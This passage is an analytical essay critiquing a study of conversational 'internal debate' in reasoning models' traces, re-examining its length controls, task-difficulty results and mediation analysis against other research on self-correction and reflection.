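The main reason is length. The paper shows trace lengths only in a chart, but R1's fourfold lead in giving suggests that its traces are several times as long as V3's. In an invented example, R1's traces are four times as long, and each doubling of length goes with a 15-point rise in the chance of repeated conflict. The two doublings would account for 30 points. If R1's share of traces with repeated conflict were 31 points higher than V3's, the regression would attribute 30 of those points to length and one to the model.

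The two analyses also measure different outcomes. The average rises when a trace has six conflicts instead of two, but the regression counts both traces as a yes because both pass its threshold. Some of R1's lead in the raw counts may therefore come from traces with far more conflicts than they needed to pass.

The gap in conflict between R1 and V3 may also be small because V3 learned to object to its own working from a relative of R1. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3 describes using an R1-series model to teach it patterns of verification and reflection. If so, the gap would understate the effect of R1's own training. The same would not apply to the Qwen pair, where the gap is large. This explanation fits the results, but the study doesn't test it.

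### Why the length control is fragile

Adjusting for length works best when both models write many traces of each length, so that the regression can compare traces of similar length. If nearly all of R1's traces are longer than V3's, it has few such comparisons. The length slope γ then comes mostly from problems where a model wrote more or less than it usually does, and the regression applies that slope to the difference in length between the two models. It assumes one slope for all six models and for every length. If the chance of repeated conflict rises quickly in short traces and levels off in long ones, a single slope will overstate or understate how much of R1's lead is due to length.

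The other difficulty is that objecting and checking make a trace longer. A trace by R1 may be short because the model found nothing to object to, so holding length constant can remove some of the behaviour that the study set out to measure. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which examines how reasoning models write less when a problem comes with a long input or in a multi-turn conversation, supports this concern. With a long input, the part of the trace before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4%, while the part after it shrank by 36.1%. In the multi-turn setting, the figures were 5.5% and 21.1%. Much of the variation in length thus came from what the models wrote after they had an answer, where one would expect to find objections and checks.

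The control may have been too strict, so the null result for conflict is less damaging to the paper than it first appears. For the same reason, the findings for behaviours that still differed after the adjustment look more secure. But a different way of adjusting for length gives results less favourable to the paper.

Using the count of giving as a rough stand-in for length, we can compare how often each behaviour occurs per hundred acts of giving. R1 has about 5.5 conflicts per hundred and V3 has about 10. R1 also has a lower rate of question-answering and somewhat lower rates of perspective shifts and reconciliation. QwQ-32B has higher rates of perspective shifts and reconciliation than its partner, roughly the same rate of conflict, and a lower rate of question-answering. So reasoning traces contain more of these behaviours in total, but not consistently more relative to their length.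 Among the roles, however, agreeing and expressing doubt are several times more frequent by this measure in both reasoning models, and asking is dozens of times more frequent.

These rates are crude, partly because the judge seems to count less finely in long texts than in short ones. They suggest that reasoning models' outputs contain more self-questioning and expressed uncertainty under either method of adjusting for length. Whether they also contain more conflict than their greater length would predict depends on the method and on the pair of models compared.

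Researchers can also avoid the regression, and any assumption about its slope, by cutting texts to the same length. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), which measures how often models reuse phrases in their reasoning, paired traces from two conditions and cut both to the length of the shorter one, or to their first 64 content words if both were longer. This method would suit debate less well, since the opening of a trace mostly sets up the problem and objections tend to come later. Comparing equal stretches from the beginning, middle and end would be fairer.

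### Different personalities, or different tasks?

Kim and colleagues also compared how much the voices in a trace differ in personality. For each of the Big Five traits, they used the spread of the voices' scores within a trace as the regression outcome and adjusted for the number of voices, so that traces with more voices wouldn't automatically count as more varied.

| Spread within a trace | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
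|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .567 | .825 |
| Agreeableness | .297 | .490 |
| Openness | .110 | .268 |
| Extraversion | .103 | .253 |
| Conscientiousness | −.291 | −.402 |
| Expertise | .179 | .250 |

The trait figures are in points on the five-point questionnaire scale. The largest possible spread is 2, when half the voices score 1 and half score 5, so a difference of .825 is considerable. Expertise is measured on a different scale, so its coefficients can't be compared with the others.

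The authors interpret the neuroticism and agreeableness results as a sign that the voices challenge one another more often. A simpler explanation is that the personality scores and the counts of doubt may well be two measurements of the same sentences. As the chemistry trace showed, a passage that expresses doubt scores high on neuroticism whatever the personality behind it. The reasoning models write many more such passages, and QwQ-32B, which expresses the most tension, also has the largest gap in neuroticism. The agreeableness scores have the same problem with passages that check for mistakes.

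In both reasoning models, the voices differ less in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues suggest that all the voices come across as engaged and dutiful, and they note a resemblance to research on human teams, where variety in extraversion and neuroticism tends to help and variety in conscientiousness tends to hurt. The resemblance is loose, because extraversion shows the smallest gap of the five traits in both pairs, and agreeableness, which shows the second largest, isn't part of the human pattern they cite. Even a closer match would show only that the judge describes the voices as it might describe a good team.

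The comparison of V3 with R1 at an equal number of voices also calls for caution. If V3 usually writes in a single voice, as it does in both printed examples, the comparison relies on its less typical traces. The paper also mentions no adjustment for length in this analysis, and a longer trace gives the judge more material from which to tell two characters apart.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

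No one appears to have published a replication on other reasoning models, or on newer ones, by early December 2026. The paper's authors have not extended it either. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), by two of them, restates the finding and again names only DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, as does the abstract on the ICML site. Jack Clark wondered in Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, why researchers at Google had tested no Google models. A likely reason is that companies seldom release the full traces of their commercial models, which a judge needs to count signs of debate. But this doesn't explain the absence of other models with downloadable weights.

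The closest independent support comes from an earlier paper, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), which divides mathematical traces into episodes such as analysis, exploration, execution and verification. Non-reasoning models spent most of their text on execution and moved forward from one stage to the next. Reasoning models spread their effort over all the stages and often looped between exploring an idea and monitoring or verifying it. Longer traces alone don't explain this difference, because it concerns the share of a trace given to each activity and the order of the activities. The finding therefore supports the view that reasoning models' text differs in kind as well as in quantity. But it isn't evidence of several voices, since the loops could equally come from one solver checking each attempt.

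Two versions of a newer Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could provide a good test of whether reasoning models debate themselves more. One is an instruction-tuned model and the other is a reasoning model. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares them on logical reasoning. The researchers chose this pair for annotation because the two have the same architecture and write traces of moderate and comparable length, which removes most of the difficulty in comparing R1 with V3. They collected 34 responses from each version and had people label the reasoning patterns, but these patterns were not conversational behaviours.

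They also found the traces hard to label. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only .29 on the reasoning model's traces and .15 on the other model's. A revised scheme raised these to .48 and .19. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces contain more explicit signals of what the model is doing. If a language model acting as judge has the same difficulty, it may miss some of the self-questioning in instruction-tuned models because it is less explicit. That would account for part of the gap that Kim and colleagues report.

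## Which tasks drew the most internal debate?

Graduate-level science questions drew the most debate. On one set of these questions, traces averaged 6.57 conflicts of perspective, compared with 0.50 for evaluating true-or-false expressions. Hard mathematics problems drew the most question-answering. Kim and colleagues conclude that dialogue increases with difficulty. Their figures broadly support this, though some easy tasks drew a surprising amount of dialogue.

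### Two measures of difficulty

The first measure is the judge's rating of how hard each problem would be for a capable language model, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). On a sample of 50 problems, the judge's ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-5.2's (intraclass correlation .745). The second measure is how many of the four instruction-tuned models answered the problem wrongly, from 0 to 4.

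The two measures have a rank correlation of .526. The paper calls this strong, but "moderate" is fairer, since a problem's rank on one measure accounts for only about 28% of the variation in ranks on the other. The calculation covers 7,738 problems, the number left after removing the 524 from IFEval, which contains instructions such as using a keyword a certain number of times (*EdgeRunner 20B*, 2025).

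Both measures of difficulty have weaknesses. The judge may rate a problem as hard when models solve it easily. The failure count depends partly on the answer format, because a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time on a question with four options but almost never on an open algebra problem. The same failure count can therefore indicate a harder problem when the question is multiple-choice.

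### The results by task

The supplement gives average counts for the ten tasks the judge rated hardest and the ten it rated easiest. Eleven of the twenty appear here.

| Task | What a problem asks | Rating (1–7) | Models that failed (0–4) | Question-answering | Perspective shifts | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | a graduate-level question in biology, physics or chemistry | 5.47 | 2.43 | 6.53 | 7.14 | 6.57 |
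| Intermediate algebra | a competition problem on, for example, polynomials | 4.80 | 2.62 | 8.12 | 6.18 | 4.21 |
| Object placement | where a character in a story would look for something that may have been moved | 4.43 | 2.42 | 4.78 | 5.20 | 4.16 |
| Geometry | a competition problem on lengths, angles or areas | 4.35 | 2.43 | 8.32 | 5.75 | 4.13 |
| Causal judgement | whether a typical person would say that one event in a story caused another | 4.16 | 1.47 | 4.31 | 5.99 | 4.57 |
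| Logical fallacies | whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises | 4.15 | 0.69 | 2.82 | 3.96 | 2.05 |
| Disambiguation | whom a pronoun refers to, if that is clear | 2.01 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 3.74 | 3.15 |
| Shuffled objects | who holds which object after a series of swaps | 1.67 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 2.46 | 0.40 |
| Boolean expressions | whether an expression such as "not True or False" is true | 1.17 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
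| Object counting | how many items of one kind are in a list | 1.15 | 0.46 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.63 |
| Logical deduction | the order of several objects, given clues | 1.08 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.84 | 3.12 |

Conflicts average about 4.4 per trace over the ten hardest tasks, compared with 1.8 over the ten easiest. These averages are not weighted by the number of problems in each task. Question-answering rises from 2.5 on the easy tasks to 6.2 on the hard ones, perspective shifts from 3.1 to 5.8, and reconciliation from 1.2 to 2.7. The supplement omits the tasks in between, including all of MMLU-Pro, so it doesn't show whether dialogue rises steadily with difficulty or jumps at some point.

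The science questions come from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), subject experts wrote them to be hard to answer with a web search. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right after searching for more than half an hour on average, while specialists got 65%.

### Easy tasks with a lot of conflict

Logical deduction is the clearest exception to the general pattern. The judge rated it the easiest task, and the instruction-tuned models seldom failed it, yet its traces average 3.12 conflicts, six times as many as Boolean expressions and close to the 3.23 for hard probability problems. The paper's main text nevertheless lists "basic logical deduction" among tasks with minimal dialogue. The study used versions with three, five and seven objects, and it is unclear from the table which of them the row covers.

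The judge may have counted ruled-out arrangements as conflicts here, as it did with failed sums in Countdown. One of its sample phrases for conflict is "This contradicts...", and someone solving an ordering puzzle by elimination will write something similar whenever a clue rules out an arrangement, even if the puzzle is easy.

Logical fallacies seem to be the opposite exception, with only 2.05 conflicts despite a high difficulty rating. The judge probably overestimated their difficulty, since on average fewer than one of the four models failed these problems. Disambiguation has 3.15 conflicts despite a low rating, but about two of the four models failed those problems, nearly as many as failed hard probability. Both tasks fit the general pattern much better when difficulty is measured by the number of models that failed.

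That leaves logical deduction and one other easy task, hyperbaton, which averages 3.28 conflicts. In hyperbaton, the solver picks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the normal order. Both tasks require comparing candidate answers, whereas counting objects, following swaps and evaluating Boolean expressions require only a fixed procedure and each average fewer than one conflict. The amount of conflict therefore seems to depend on the kind of work a task requires as well as on its difficulty.

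### How far to trust the task figures

Three of the ten hardest tasks are versions of the same test, GPQA. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, GPQA has an Extended set of 546 questions, which contains a Main set of 448, which in turn contains a Diamond set of 198. Kim and colleagues sampled 474, 380 and 161 questions from these sets, 1,015 in total. At most 546 of those can be different, so at least 469 are repeats. If GPQA counts as one task, the average for the hard group falls from 4.4 conflicts to about 4.0, still more than twice the average for the easy group. The repeats also mean that the study has at most 7,793 distinct problems, not 8,262, and that the confidence intervals in its model comparisons are probably slightly too narrow.

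The table doesn't name the model that produced the traces, but the passage that cites it is about DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B is an unlikely source, because to reach its overall average, the omitted tasks would have to average more than seven conflicts per trace, which is higher than any task in the table. However, the table's figures for question-answering and perspective shifts don't match R1's overall averages, so the table is more useful for comparing tasks than for establishing exact amounts.

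More importantly, it does not show how much the dialogue helped on each task. The paper reports accuracy by task only for its experiments on Countdown and political headlines, neither of which is among the six benchmarks. Debate may have helped R1 most on graduate science, or R1 may have produced a lot of it there and still answered wrongly.

In other research, a task could draw more self-correction without any gain in accuracy. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on six benchmarks, using 15 models of three to nine billion parameters. The reasoning models corrected themselves more on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, they were also more than twice as likely to reach the right answer after a judge had found a flaw in their reasoning. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, they recovered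 from such flaws less often than the instruction-tuned models (11.1% against 24.5%) and were less accurate overall (54.1% against 58.4%).

### Does difficulty cause the dialogue?

The task averages are not adjusted for length, and harder problems tend to produce longer traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports this for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The correct answer also appeared more times in the traces for harder problems. The researchers use that count as a sign of self-verification, so some of the extra checking came after the model had found the answer. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found that correct solutions generally grew longer as a task required more steps. A difficult problem could therefore produce more questions and objections just because its trace is longer.

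Length can't be the whole explanation, because the mix of behaviours also changes between tasks. If longer traces just contained proportionally more of everything, the ratio of question-answering to conflict would stay about the same. But question-answering is twice as common as conflict in geometry, while the two are about equally common in GPQA Diamond and logical deduction. The difference probably comes from what each task requires, though it may also come from how the judge applies its definitions to different subjects.

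Models also fail more often on hard problems. In *LongReasonArena*, failed traces were substantially longer than successful ones, and much of the extra text went back and forth over wrong or unstable hypotheses. A judge that counts changes of approach would probably give such traces a high score for debate.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On visual puzzles, the models generally wrote more about the items that took people longer. But when several models attempted the same puzzle, those that failed usually wrote more than those that succeeded. Failed traces also contained about 0.43 more words such as "wait" and "hmm" per thousand characters, after adjustments for the puzzle, the model and trace length. This hedging result comes from one task. On a test of relational reasoning, failed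 traces stood out for repetition instead, and the length results depended on how Wang fitted the comparison.

Kim and colleagues' task averages combine right and wrong answers, so they can't distinguish the effort a hard problem requires from unproductive reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Separate averages for right and wrong answers would help, but the amount of checking may still matter less than how much of the reasoning fails. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the share of steps in abandoned or failed branches predicted correctness better than the length of a trace or the proportion spent on review. This held for all ten reasoning models in the study and at different levels of difficulty.

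Difficulty can also be hard to distinguish from unfamiliarity. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. The number of steps the algorithm needed was an exact measure of difficulty. The model's traces got longer with difficulty to some extent on mazes like those in its training, but not on mazes of a very different design. On 100 grids with no walls, the model produced only five valid plans and sometimes wrote until it ran out of space. It learned by imitating a search procedure and never wrote in ordinary language, so the result may not apply to R1. Still, graduate-level chemistry is probably both harder than counting objects and rarer in R1's training data, and either difference could make R1's traces longer.

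The best way to remove these complications is to compare several attempts by one model at the same problem. Nyandwi and colleagues did this with eight traces from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. Traces with self-correction were right about 27 percentage points more often than traces of the same problem without it, while expressions of doubt made almost no difference. Yet when the researchers pooled all their language-only models and problems, traces with doubt were right about 14 points less often, most likely because models express doubt on problems they find hard. The self-correction figure is less reliable, because the judge saw the correct answer before labelling each trace and may have been readier to recognise a correction when the trace reached that answer.

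The same study also compared reasoning models of different sizes on one set of visual mathematics problems. Doubt appeared in 66.7% of responses from the smallest model (two billion parameters) and 43.7% of those from the largest (32 billion), for which the problems were presumably easier. This supports Kim and colleagues' view that difficulty brings out at least some of the behaviour they count, though the comparison measured doubt, not conflict between perspectives.

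## How much of the accuracy advantage goes with the dialogue?

By the paper's own method, social behaviours explain about a quarter of the reasoning models' lead in accuracy. Kim and colleagues use this term for the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of socio-emotional roles, and they estimate the share at more than 20%. Their text and supplementary table differ on the rest of the lead, but the table supports this claim. It also shows that nearly all of the social share comes from expressions of agreement and satisfaction. The contributions of the four conversational behaviours roughly cancel out, and the two behaviours closest to debate are associated with slightly lower accuracy.

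### How mediation analysis divides a lead

In an invented example, model A answers 70% of a set of problems correctly and model B answers 50%. On average, A checks its work three times per trace and B checks once. Among traces by the same model, each extra check is associated with a 4-point higher chance of a correct answer. A's two extra checks therefore account for 2 × 4 = 8 points of its 20-point lead. Statisticians call the other 12 points the direct effect, which is misleading because they include the effects of everything that was not measured, such as better arithmetic or wider knowledge.

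A path can also have several steps. If A asks four more questions per trace than B, and each question goes with a quarter of an extra check, the questions account for one of A's two extra checks. At four points of accuracy per check, the path from questions through checks to accuracy accounts for 4 × 0.25 × 4 = 4 points of A's lead. The analyst multiplies the numbers along each path and adds the products, and the total should equal the lead.

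The 8-point estimate assumes that checking causes the 4-point gain associated with each check. But the number of checks in each trace wasn't randomized. If a model checks more when it already has a promising solution, some of that gain comes from the solution rather than the checks, and removing the checks would lower accuracy by less than 8 points.

### The paper's model

Kim and colleagues used a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together. In simplified form, the equations for each trace are:

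Correct = β·R + Σₖ δₖ·Socialₖ + Σ_c θ_c·Cog_c + β_L·log(Length) + error

Socialₖ = λₖ·R + error

Cog_c = φ_c·R + Σₖ ψ_ck·Socialₖ + error

R is 1 if DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B generated the trace, and 0 if one of the four instruction-tuned models did. The eight Social variables are counts of question-answering, perspective shifts, conflicts, reconciliations, and the asking, giving, positive and negative roles. The four Cog variables are counts of verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a coefficient of .01 in the first equation means one percentage point of accuracy.

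The equations give four paths from the kind of model to a right answer:

- The direct path is β, the part of the lead that none of the counts captures.
- The social path is Σₖ λₖδₖ. For each behaviour, it multiplies the reasoning models' extra instances per trace (λₖ) by the change in accuracy that goes with each instance (δₖ).
- The cognitive path is Σ_c φ_cθ_c, which does the same for checking, backtracking and the other two habits.
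- The social-then-cognitive path is Σₖ Σ_c λₖψ_ckθ_c. It covers cases in which, for example, a question prompts a check and the check goes with a right answer.

The last formula in the supplement has δₖ where it should have λₖ. A path that begins with the kind of model has to include λₖ, which links the model to the behaviour. With the published coefficients, the printed formula gives about .00002, while the corrected one gives about .012, which matches the reported .01. The authors evidently calculated the path correctly but made a mistake when writing down the formula.

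The analysis excludes IFEval, whose answers were hard to score, which leaves 7,738 problems. According to the table notes, the model includes a separate constant for each problem, as the earlier regressions did.

It differs from those regressions in two ways that affect the result. First, R compares the two reasoning models with all four instruction-tuned models together, rather than in matched pairs. The table labels this variable "DeepSeek-R1", but its coefficient for question-answering is 4.01, the difference between the average count for both reasoning models (6.71) and for all four others (2.70). The accuracy lead is therefore partly over an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and some of it may not come from training for reasoning.

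The mediation analysis also adjusts for trace length only in the accuracy equation. The λ values are unadjusted differences in average counts, so they include the extra questions and conflicts that come with longer traces. R1's excess of conflict over DeepSeek-V3 nearly disappeared when the earlier regression adjusted for length, but the mediation analysis includes all of it.

### Parts that do not add up to the total

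The supplement's text gives a figure for each path. Most of them can be checked against its table of coefficients:

| Path | Figure in the text | Recalculated from the table |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | .06 | .253 |
| Social | .07 | .05 to .08 |
| Cognitive | −.00 | −.000 |
| Social-then-cognitive | .01 | .012 |
| Total | .26 | about .33 |

The paper's text and table agree on the three indirect paths but not on the direct path or the total. The four paths in the text add up to .14, but the text gives a total of .26. Replacing the text's figure for the direct path with the table's brings the sum to .333.

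The two paths that begin with social behaviours add up to .08, which is 57% of the total if the total is .14, 31% if it is .26 and 24% if it is .333. According to the caption of the paper's mediation chart, each share is one path divided by the sum of all the paths. The 24% best fits this description and the claim of more than 20%, so the chart is probably based on the table's figure of .253.

The treatment of length may explain the discrepancy. The accuracy equation has a length coefficient of −.134, so doubling the length of a trace goes with a loss of about 9 points, with everything else in the equation held constant. If the reasoning models' traces are about four times as long, judging by their counts of giving, the loss would be about 19 points. The paper's definition of the total effect leaves this loss out. Subtracting it from .333 leaves a lead of about .14 or .15, close to the sum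 of the parts in the text. The .06 could therefore come from a version of the analysis that combined the loss from length with the direct path.

This reconstruction would also fit the figure of over 60% in the abstract on Google's publications site, because the numerator would be about the same and the denominator less than half as large. A table of the six models' accuracy on the 7,738 problems would show which total is closer to the real gap, but the paper doesn't include one.

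The social behaviours account for 24% of the accuracy advantage, so the abstract's unqualified claim that they account for the advantage is too strong. The abstract also says that dialogue helps by encouraging useful cognitive strategies, but this adds about one point of accuracy, or less than 4% of the total. About 60% of that point comes from giving information, opinions and suggestions, which all the models do constantly and which is the least conversational of the eight measures.

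### Agreement makes up most of the social share

The table of coefficients also shows how much each behaviour contributes to the social path:

| Measure | Extra instances per trace (λ) | Change in accuracy per instance (δ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | 4.01 | .009 | +.036 |
| Perspective shift | 3.27 | −.006 | −.020 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.76 | −.006 | −.017 |
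| Reconciliation | 1.75 | .001 | +.002 |
| Positive roles | 4.02 | .020 | +.080 |
| Negative roles | 9.18 | −.001 | −.009 |
| Asking | 3.28 | .001 | +.003 |
| Giving | 46.81 | −.000 | −.023 to 0 |

The range for giving is wide because the table rounds coefficients to three decimal places. The coefficient for giving could be anything from zero to −.0005, and the reasoning models give so much more information that the difference matters. The other contributions add up to .076, so any value in the range is roughly compatible with the reported .07.

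Positive roles contribute .080, slightly more than the whole social path. The gain from question-answering almost exactly offsets the combined loss from shifts and conflicts. Together, the four conversational behaviours contribute about .002, or a fifth of a percentage point. With rounding, the total could be anywhere from −.004 to +.008, which is still very small compared with the accuracy advantage of .333.

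The positive roles consist mostly of agreement. R1 averages 3.59 instances of agreement per trace, 0.50 of tension release (jokes, laughter or satisfaction) and almost none of solidarity. The paper's annotated chemistry trace contains "Yes, that makes sense", and one of its successful Countdown traces ends with "Yes, that's it!" and "Perfect!".

A solver is likely to express agreement after finding a solution that works. In that case the right answer causes the agreement, but the analysis treats agreement as a cause of the right answer. Counts over a whole trace can't distinguish the two, because they don't record whether the agreement came before or after the solution. Confirming an intermediate step may help a model build on it, but eight points seems too large a contribution to come from that alone.

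The best evidence for the paper in this table is the result for question-answering. Each instance is associated with almost one more point of accuracy, controlling for the other behaviours and length, and the estimate is about eight times its standard error. But question-asking, which better measures whether a model questions itself, has a coefficient close to zero (p = .367).

### What the negative coefficients mean

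The coefficients for perspective shifts and conflict are both −.006, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either (p < .001 and p = .001), but the analysis doesn't establish that debate makes reasoning models either less or more accurate.

The conflict coefficient estimates how accuracy differs between traces that have the same numbers of questions, shifts, agreements, verifications and backtracks, but different numbers of conflicts. These behaviours seldom vary separately, partly because the judge can count one sentence as several of them, as it did with the failed Countdown sums. If a conflict normally comes with a check and a new approach, an extra conflict with neither is unusual, perhaps an objection that the model raised but did not follow up. The negative coefficient may mostly reflect these unusual conflicts rather than conflict in general. When measures overlap this much, a regression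 can also give one a positive coefficient and another a negative one, even though each rises with accuracy on its own.

The coefficients may also reflect differences between models. Each model wrote only one trace per problem, and R records only whether the model was a reasoning model. The equations therefore attribute any remaining difference in accuracy between, say, the smaller Llama and V3 to the behaviours. The smaller Llama has more conflicts and shifts per trace than V3 and is probably much less accurate because of its size, which alone would lower the coefficients for both behaviours. QwQ-32B also has more conflicts and shifts than R1, which is about twenty times larger. Differences between models could also inflate the coefficient for positive roles, since V3 has the highest average for these among the instruction-tuned models.

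The per-instance coefficients would be easier to trust if they had been estimated within a single model, using several attempts at each problem. As it stands, the analysis shows that the reasoning models' traces contain more of certain behaviours, and that some of these go with right answers across a mixed group of six models. *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a sympathetic essay on the forum LessWrong, also treats the comparison of traces as evidence of correlation and looks to the paper's experiments for evidence of cause.

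### Why doubt and error go together

Studies of a single model have their own difficulty. Because hard problems produce both more doubt and more wrong answers, the two can go together even if doubt has no effect. An invented example with 200 traces shows how:

| | Traces with doubt | Right | Traces without doubt | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Hard problem | 60 | 18 (30%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
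| Both together | 70 | 27 (39%) | 130 | 93 (72%) |

On each problem, the model is right equally often whether or not its trace expresses doubt. Combining the problems makes traces with doubt look 33 points less accurate, but only because most of them are attempts at the hard problem.

Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes this effect. The usual method is to subtract each problem's average from both the behaviour and the accuracy or, equivalently, to give each problem its own constant in a regression. Problems that the model always or never solves then contribute nothing. The constants in the paper's mediation model also control for problem difficulty, but the attempts being compared there come from six different language models.

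Comparing repeated attempts by one model can still mislead. An attempt may go wrong early through an unlucky choice of method, and the model may then express doubt because it is stuck. The doubt would accompany a wrong answer without causing it. A stronger comparison is between the answers before and after the model reconsiders within one trace, because the problem, the model and the earlier working are all the same.

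### Several attempts at the same problem

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* used the repeated-attempts design on ten reasoning models, including an earlier release of DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, or about 8,000 traces per model. A language model labelled each passage as progress or review, where review meant checking, restating, deleting or going back over earlier work. Its labels matched human labels 90% of the time.

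For most of the models, attempts with a larger share of review were correct less often than other attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were also less accurate, and the relationship was clearest on harder mathematics problems. These results bear on the paper's claim because much of what the judge counts as conflict or a perspective shift would be review under these definitions. The categories don't match exactly, since review also includes plain repetition, which no one would expect to help.

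Some exceptions favoured the paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, was more accurate on mathematics when it spent more of its trace on review. Some DeepSeek models also occasionally did better on the easier problems with more review and longer traces. The link between review and accuracy thus seems to depend on the model and the difficulty of the task.

The study also tested whether abandoned attempts do harm. When the researchers removed a failed branch from traces that had ended in wrong answers, the models reached the right answer substantially more often. An objection may therefore stop a bad line of reasoning, but the model may still be worse off than if it had never started it, because the abandoned text continues to influence what comes next.

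*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) reports that accuracy falls noticeably as responses get longer, but a classifier given only a response's length was poor at predicting whether the response was correct.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for moments when a model abandons one strategy and adopts another in the middle of a trace. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning, saved copies at intervals and collected more than a million traces on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a blocked car. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a shift, and it agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of .79 on the mathematics problems).

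Their headline comparison shows how strongly problem difficulty can affect the results. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and other traces 16.44%. But more than four-fifths of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which that model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, traces with a shift were 18.4 percentage points less accurate. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap to 8.3 points, so more than half of it was due to problem difficulty.

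On crosswords, traces with a shift were 10.5 points more accurate than traces without one. Among attempts at the same clue, the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, which could be due to chance (p = .26). Solving a cryptic clue often requires abandoning the obvious reading, so a change of approach might well help more there than in algebra. The advantage also depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's choice of words, and it reversed at the highest setting for that model.

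These results are only a rough guide to R1. Their definition of a shift is much stricter than the paper's definition of a perspective shift, and only 6.3% of all traces had a shift that met it. The trained models were also weak reasoners. The smallest solved 31% of the mathematics problems before training and 35% afterwards.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did test R1 itself, but their figures for it are unreliable. Their text says that between 0% and 0.25% of its traces contained a shift, while a table puts the figure at 4.96%. The same table gives R1 an accuracy of 54% on traces without a shift, on a test where the best models exceed 95%. The scoring may have been too strict, or many of the answers may have been cut off.

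The most favourable result for the paper is still the large advantage that Nyandwi and colleagues found for self-corrected traces. They used the same basic design as the two studies with mostly negative results, so difficulty can't explain the disagreement. Their judge's knowledge of the right answers may explain part of it, and differences in what the studies counted probably explain the rest. Self-correction suggests that an error was fixed, whereas review, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt can occur without fixing anything. If this explanation is right, the amount of self-questioning matters less than whether it finds a mistake, which the paper's counts don't record.

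### The answer before and after reflection

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, compared answers within each trace. They studied eight reasoning models, including the release of DeepSeek-R1 that Kim and colleagues used and the small Llama model that Kim and colleagues later steered. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model identified each point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human raters accepted 94% of the 426 candidates they checked. The researchers defined reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

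More than 90% of reflections repeated the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

This is the clearest evidence that much of the visible self-questioning in reasoning models contributes little to the final answer. It also helps explain why agreement has a large coefficient in the paper's mediation model. A trace that reaches the right answer early and then confirms it several times contains a lot of agreement and counts as correct, even though the agreement did not help produce the answer.

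But the study measures only what happens after a model has proposed an answer. An objection that stops a mistaken calculation halfway through comes before the first proposed answer, so any benefit from it appears as a better first answer. R1's "not benzene" interruption, for example, comes while the model is still working out the first step of the synthesis, long before it considers the answer options. The finding therefore limits the value of late checking, but debate may still help while a model is searching for a solution.

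The two kinds of self-questioning also seem to vary differently with difficulty. Kang and colleagues found more reflections on easier problems, whereas Kim and colleagues found more dialogue on harder ones. On the hardest problems, the models took longer to reach a first answer and returned to it less often, so most of the dialogue on those problems probably comes before the first answer.

Training on reflective text also seems to improve a model's first answers much more than its ability to correct them. Kang and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on worked solutions cut off after a set number of candidate answers, from one to six, keeping the number of tokens the same in every training set. Models trained on solutions cut off after the sixth answer were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on solutions cut off after the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75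 points of that gain, and better corrections for only 0.3.

Final accuracy can also miss useful changes that a model fails to keep. *AhaPro* (2026) uses rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for words, to track what happens after a model reconsiders. It separates finding a better intermediate solution from carrying that solution through to the answer. In one of its examples, the model reaches a better solution partway through the trace and then loses it. Scoring only the final answer would count that reconsideration as useless, even though the mistake was dropping the better solution afterward.

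## Does strengthening a conversational feature make a model more accurate?

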